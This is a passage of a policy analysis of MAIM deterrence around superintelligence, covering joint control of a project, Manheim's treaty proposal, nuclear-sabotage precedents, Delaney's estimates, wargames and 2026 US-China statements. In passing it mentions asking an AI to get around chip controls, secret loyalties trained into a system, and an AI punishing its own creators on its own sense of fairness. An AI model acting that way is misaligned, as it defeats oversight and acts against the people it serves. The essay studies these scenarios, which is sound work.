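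A leading state that wanted to escape joint control could move its system to chips outside the scheme, tamper with the controls, or ask its AI to find a way around them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend seals, cameras and regular inspections to reveal tampering, though mainly to stop smuggling, and they do not expect controls on chips to be perfectly secure. A joint switch could therefore give warning and delay an escape, but the other states would still need a way to respond, which for Hendrycks and colleagues would be sabotage.

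### A supervised recursion

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, expresses the hope that AI short of superintelligence will make countries richer and less hostile during the standoff. Several countries could then supervise the slow recursion that the paper would allow, and share its benefits.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". A supervised recursion would also depend on a treaty, so by the same reasoning it would need the threat of sabotage behind it. The purpose of that threat would change from preventing the project to keeping its members together.

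The joint project's slow pace would make leaving more tempting. Thorough human review makes a recursion safer but limits it to the speed at which people can work. Suppose the project advances at twice the ordinary pace, and one member takes a copy of the system and runs it at ten times the ordinary pace. After six months, the defector would have made sixty months of ordinary progress and the others twelve, a gap of four years. A late defection would also start from a more capable system than an early one.

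The risk of one member taking over would depend on how the members divided the equipment. If most of the chips were in one country, its government could seize them and expel the foreign supervisors. If each member had a copy of the system and enough chips to run it, a government would gain much less by seizing one site. But each extra copy would be another that the project had to keep under control and protect from theft.

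Sharing the benefits raises a similar issue. In discussing automation within a country, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a government that hands out wealth can later withhold it, so they suggest giving each citizen control over some computing power as leverage. The same reasoning applies between states. After a quarrel, a member state could still use chips on its own territory, but it would receive promised payments only if the payer chose to keep making them.

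Rewards can still help, and Mueller advises that they work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. A continuing supply of medicines or income would give a weaker member a reason to stay in the project. It would do less to restrain the strongest member, because that member would be giving up the most.

### Alignment under joint control

Under joint control, alignment matters much more to a rival. For the rival with U = 100 and D = 60, perfect alignment reduced the threat only from 72 to 60. If joint control lowers D to 10, because no member can easily turn the system on another, perfect alignment reduces the threat from 37 at q = 0.3 to 10 at q = 0.

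Alignment now removes nearly three quarters of the threat instead of a sixth. If q were 0.4, the threat would be 46, above the threshold of 40 used before, so sabotage would be worthwhile even though no single country controlled the system. A state might therefore attack a dangerous joint project that it would have left alone if the project were safe.

The members would have to align the system differently than a single government would. It would have to follow only their joint instructions, because a system that tried to do whatever any member wanted could help one of them against the rest. Each member would also want to know that the others' engineers had not trained a secret loyalty into it.

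Joint control would make some of the evidence easier to get. Supervisors from every member country could watch the training from the start, whereas a foreign inspector of a national project would see only what the host government allowed. The members would also have less reason to hide the inner workings of the model from each other, since they would already share the model. They could still distrust the results, but all of them would have a direct interest in finding out whether the system was safe.

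### Manheim's proposal

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests another way to discourage a late betrayal. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed AI treaty should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence that the treaty-breaker built could enforce this agreement. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward its creators, or might even punish them. The agreement would be so well known that developers would struggle to keep it out of the system's training data.

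This would cost almost nothing and could support any treaty. It is also meant to keep the state from outgrowing its enforcer, the part of the commitment problem that defeats most pledges, by having the enforcer grow stronger along with the state.

Suppose a state would gain 100 by successfully betraying the treaty, but an AI that enforced the treaty would cancel this gain and impose a loss of 50. If e is the chance that the AI does so, the expected gain from betrayal is 100 × (1 − e) − 50 × e, or 100 − 150 × e. The state is therefore better off keeping the treaty only if e is above two thirds.

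A state planning a betrayal would try to make e as low as possible. Manheim acknowledges that it might build an intent-aligned system that would serve its creators and ignore earlier agreements. He thinks this would be disastrous for the creators too, because such a system would be untrustworthy. His argument holds for a system that ignores agreements in general, including those with its owners. But a controlled superintelligence, in the sense used in the MAIM debate, would obey its own government and disregard that government's promises to others. If a state knew how to build one, the agreement would give it little reason to hold back.

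The proposal would have more effect while alignment is uncertain. A government that could not tell whether its system would follow orders or act on its own sense of fairness would have to account for some risk of punishment. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at the margin, and progress in intent alignment would reduce even that.

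## Whether governments act as the theory predicts

As far as the public record shows, no government has had to decide whether to sabotage a superintelligence project that was close to success. The nearest precedents are nuclear weapons programmes, which governments have often feared and sometimes attacked. Proof that a programme was safe might have stopped attackers who were afraid of accidents, but it would not have reassured those who feared what the owner would do with a working weapon.

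### Nuclear programmes

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over China's first atomic bomb. President Kennedy saw a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. His officials considered responses ranging from diplomatic pressure to covert sabotage and air attack. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

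The United States worried that China would threaten its neighbours and take more risks in Asia once it had the bomb. A State Department analyst argued that this fear was exaggerated, because China's arsenal would be tiny beside America's and its leaders would probably use it to deter attack. Bombing China's nuclear programme might start a war and would probably only delay the bomb. American intelligence also had incomplete information about the programme. It expected a plutonium bomb, but the first Chinese device used uranium.

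In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would "prefer to have a Chinese test take place" than attack China's nuclear sites at that point. They kept the option of striking the sites if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its bomb a month later.

Iran's nuclear programme came under attack more than once. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally acknowledged it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that even this successful attack probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching uranium.

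In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Both governments said they wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, although the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building one. The attackers were responding to what Iran might soon be able to do, so a perfect safety record at its plants would have made no difference.

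The table adds four other well-known cases.

| Threatened state | Feared programme | What the threatened state did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China, 1964 | Held back | China tested a bomb that October |
| Soviet Union | China, 1969 | Sounded out other governments about an attack, then held back | China kept its arsenal |
| Israel | Iraq, 1981 | Bombed a reactor | Iraq started a larger, secret programme |
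| United States | North Korea, 1994 | Planned a strike, then negotiated | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Israel | Syria, 2007 | Bombed a suspected reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| United States and Israel | Iran, by 2010 | Covert sabotage | Iran replaced the machines |
| Israel and United States | Iran, 2025 | Bombed several sites | Early American estimates of the delay ran from months to two years |

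In each case, the threatened state feared what its rival would do with a weapon, or the power the rival would gain by having one. This supports the half of MAIM that concerns a controlled superintelligence. But three of the seven threatened states did not attack, and famous cases like these probably make attacks look more common than they are, because there is little record of governments that never considered attacking.

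Governments that feared a neighbour's nuclear accidents have responded with aid and diplomatic pressure rather than force. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Western European countries worried about other Soviet-designed reactors and offered money and expertise to make them safer. The European Union also made closing some older reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania and Bulgaria. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor accident cannot kill everyone, and a government that expected human extinction might be much less patient. Still, the record gives more reason to expect sabotage from states that fear domination than from states that fear an accident.

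None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, whereas a Chinese attack on an American AI project, or the reverse, would be an attack on a nuclear power. The motive might be stronger, though, because a superintelligence might give its owner a strategic monopoly, which a North Korean bomb could never have done.

The closest precedent for one country alone holding a revolutionary weapon is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union responded with espionage and a crash programme of its own. It had little chance of destroying the American programme, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would have done with better means. The United States did not use the monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb, although some prominent Americans wanted to attack while they still could, and in 1954 the Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war. This might reassure a rival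 only somewhat, because the early American arsenal was small and fell far short of giving complete dominance.

### Whether the threat is believable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubted that states could carry out the threat. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The three also thought that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. They therefore feared a hair-trigger standoff.

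The point about hundreds of targets is strongest if the aim is to shut down a whole industry. An attacker that only wanted to delay one leading project would need to attack far fewer, though Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres and shift training to other sites.

They also doubt that leaders would be sure enough to act. A government would need great confidence that a particular project would be decisive, not just a belief that superintelligence might one day be, and its own scientists may be telling it that they are close behind. The threatened government may not give way, either because it thinks the other side is bluffing or because its domestic opponents may portray any negotiation as giving in to blackmail.

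Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so Washington might not take another one seriously. A missile attack would be especially dangerous because the United States might not be able to tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less far-fetched if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, much as Johnson's advisers were more willing to strike China's nuclear sites during a war.

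Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics underestimate how much security agencies routinely do. It is the agencies' job to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. Many American security analysts already know the argument for MAIM, and it would be rash to assume that their Chinese counterparts are less alert. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but say this would be true in any race to superintelligence.

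This makes espionage and preparations for sabotage very likely. We can infer less from it about whether a president or a general secretary would approve an attack, since those leaders would answer for the retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". The American decision of 1964 is a reason to doubt that, because the United States was far stronger than China and had no agreement with it, yet still let it build the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that a few Chinese warheads threatened American influence but not American independence, so the case is weak evidence of how a rival facing conquest would act.

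In April 2025, before AI did much of the work of AI research, MIRI's David Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. One possible answer is that governments do not yet believe the danger is close. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China seems to think in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

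That is weak evidence against the theory, which predicts sabotage only when a rival's project looks decisive. But it raises the possibility that a government will notice too late. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American success could take them by surprise.

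### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to put numbers on these judgements. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and breaks the descriptive claim into three steps, each of which assumes the steps before it:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
2. China then sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
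3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60 per cent.

He uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

These figures are one analyst's judgements and are not based on data. Delaney says he multiplied them as "largely independent". Multiplying is correct even when the steps affect each other, provided that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, but this is hard to do consistently. Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back, so anyone who lowers the third figure should probably lower the second as well.

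The 25 per cent is also the chance of the whole sequence, including American retreat. On the same figures, there is a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China fears disempowerment and carries out serious sabotage. In about 17 of those 42 cases, the United States does not back down. Serious sabotage is therefore considerably more likely than successful deterrence on Delaney's numbers.

Readers disputed the estimate in both directions. One commenter was 90 per cent confident that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI, because dangerous capabilities such as automated hacking would soon force its leaders to pay attention. The commenter thought China's habit of keeping up with the United States would be motive enough for theft and minor sabotage, even if China did not expect American dominance, but gave direct strikes only about a 20 per cent chance.

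| Step | Delaney | Commenter, low-level sabotage | Commenter, extreme sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is worried enough | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| China acts | 60% | 95% | 20% |
| The United States slows or backs down | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| All three | 25% | 60% | 13% |

The commenter gives 17 per cent for the last figure, but the three numbers multiply to about 13 per cent. The columns are not strictly comparable, because Delaney counts only sabotage that causes a delay of at least six months. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 25 and 60 per cent.

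The commenter expects low-level sabotage to go on for a few years and then stop working, which would delay superintelligence by a few years at most. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, which is cheap enough to hide. AI might also secure projects so well that hackers could no longer get in. In either case, China might give up on sabotage and race.

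A second commenter found Delaney's first figure, 70 per cent, much too high. The commenter argues that China's leaders are older politicians who rose through the party hierarchy and will find the idea of superintelligence outlandish without clear evidence of a threat. Chinese technology executives, the commenter adds, can always assure them that the country is only slightly behind. The commenter also doubts that the United States would overthrow the Communist Party even if it could, and thinks a reasonable member of the Politburo would doubt it too. Halving Delaney's first figure to 35 per cent would cut the total to about 13 per cent.

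None of these estimates is specifically for a superintelligence that its owner controls. Delaney bases his 70 per cent partly on the risk that a misaligned system could disempower both China and the United States. If convincing proof of alignment removed that fear and lowered the 70 per cent to, say, 50 per cent, his overall estimate would fall from 25 per cent to 18 per cent. The actual drop would depend on how much of China's fear is about the United States, which Delaney does not say.

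### Simulations

Games let researchers watch people make such decisions, though without real consequences. RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise reverses Delaney's roles and makes the United States the threatened state. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Participants played senior American security officials and had to recommend a course of action to the president after a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser.

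They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and asked for government support.

The response participants favoured depended largely on which danger they took more seriously. Those who played down threats to humanity and worried about falling behind tended to favour countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant cutting short the government's normal procedures.

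The same division appears in how governments have bombed nuclear programmes but handled unsafe reactors patiently. It suggests that alignment may not reassure rivals. Proof that China's system was safe would have weakened the case of the participants who wanted a deal, but left the others as worried as before about Chinese power. This conclusion rests on only six runs with American participants. The exercise also concerned AGI rather than superintelligence, and countering China's progress can mean steps much milder than sabotage.

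Sabotage is common in other tabletop exercises. In Superintelligence Rising and a game based on the *AI 2027* scenario, Abecassis has seen the American and Chinese sides covertly sabotage each other's AI projects. The result was fairly stable because both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He has never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development, though he warns that his sample is limited.

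*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising over four years. Players widely used cyber operations, mainly for espionage, and found it hard to cooperate.

Wargame players may be quicker to attack than real officials because nobody dies if they misjudge, the session ends within hours, and a game about an AI race encourages them to think of AI as decisive. The exercises are therefore better at showing what kinds of conflict are plausible than at predicting how often they would happen. The most relevant result for MAIM is Abecassis's observation that sabotage slowed projects but didn't stop them or persuade their owners to give up.

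A formal model gives a similar result. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Two countries can have reason to sabotage each other even if neither fears conquest or a runaway AI. In an invented example, each country grows by 4 if neither sabotages the other and by 2 if both do. If only one does, it grows by 5 and its victim by 1. Each country then grows more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1. Proof of alignment would not change this, because neither country is acting out of fear. The result does depend on the payoffs. If retaliation lowered the lone saboteur's growth from 5 to 3, neither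 country would gain by breaking a peace that both expected to last.

### What officials said in 2026

The fullest recent Chinese statement is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a journal run by the country's internet regulator. It appeared on 13 September 2026, just after leading American AI executives called for slower development. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen named six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime.

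Much of the essay is about enemies deliberately using AI. Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that Chen's greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread political rumours and deepen social divisions. Chen also warned that AI could help foreign intelligence services collect state secrets, and was getting better at finding flaws in computer systems and writing software to exploit them. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, summarizes the ministry's fear that cheap, human-sounding propaganda could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

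These are fears of AI that works as its owner intends. A propaganda system that reliably followed orders would worry Chen more than an unreliable one. The essay therefore supports the idea that a regime can feel threatened by a rival's controlled AI even when its own nuclear deterrent is secure.

But none of this requires superintelligence, and Chen's remedy is far from MAIM. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted China to set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, so that the technology could develop in a healthy and orderly way. According to Syzov, Chen came closest to complaining about dominance when he warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology, monopolize industry standards and build closed systems. His concern there was economic, since a country might be shut out of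 markets, which is a much smaller loss than conquest.

Beijing's refusal to slow down is also hard to reconcile with a strong fear of American superintelligence. A government that expected the country leading the race to dominate it should welcome a slowdown. Beijing might still refuse if it saw the proposal as a way to keep China behind, especially since Amodei, one of the executives calling for a slower pace, wanted to keep export controls on chips.

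Public accounts of the US-China talks in autumn 2026 mainly concern dangers other than a rival's controlled superintelligence. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. Such a channel is mainly useful for accidents. It could also prevent a war by mistake, for instance if one country's AI escaped and damaged the other's networks, and the damage looked like a deliberate attack.

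In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in Lima in November 2024, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

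A promise of human control covers the risk that people lose control of AI and, in the military case, that machines act on their own. It does not limit what the humans in charge may order. An American superintelligence that always obeyed the president would satisfy the Chinese wording, as would a Chinese one that always obeyed Xi. In these accounts, neither government assured the other about how it would use a decisive lead.

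Public statements are a poor guide to what governments fear or plan in private. Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev about the Chinese bomb stayed secret for years, and a government preparing to sabotage a rival's AI would also have good reason to keep its plans secret.
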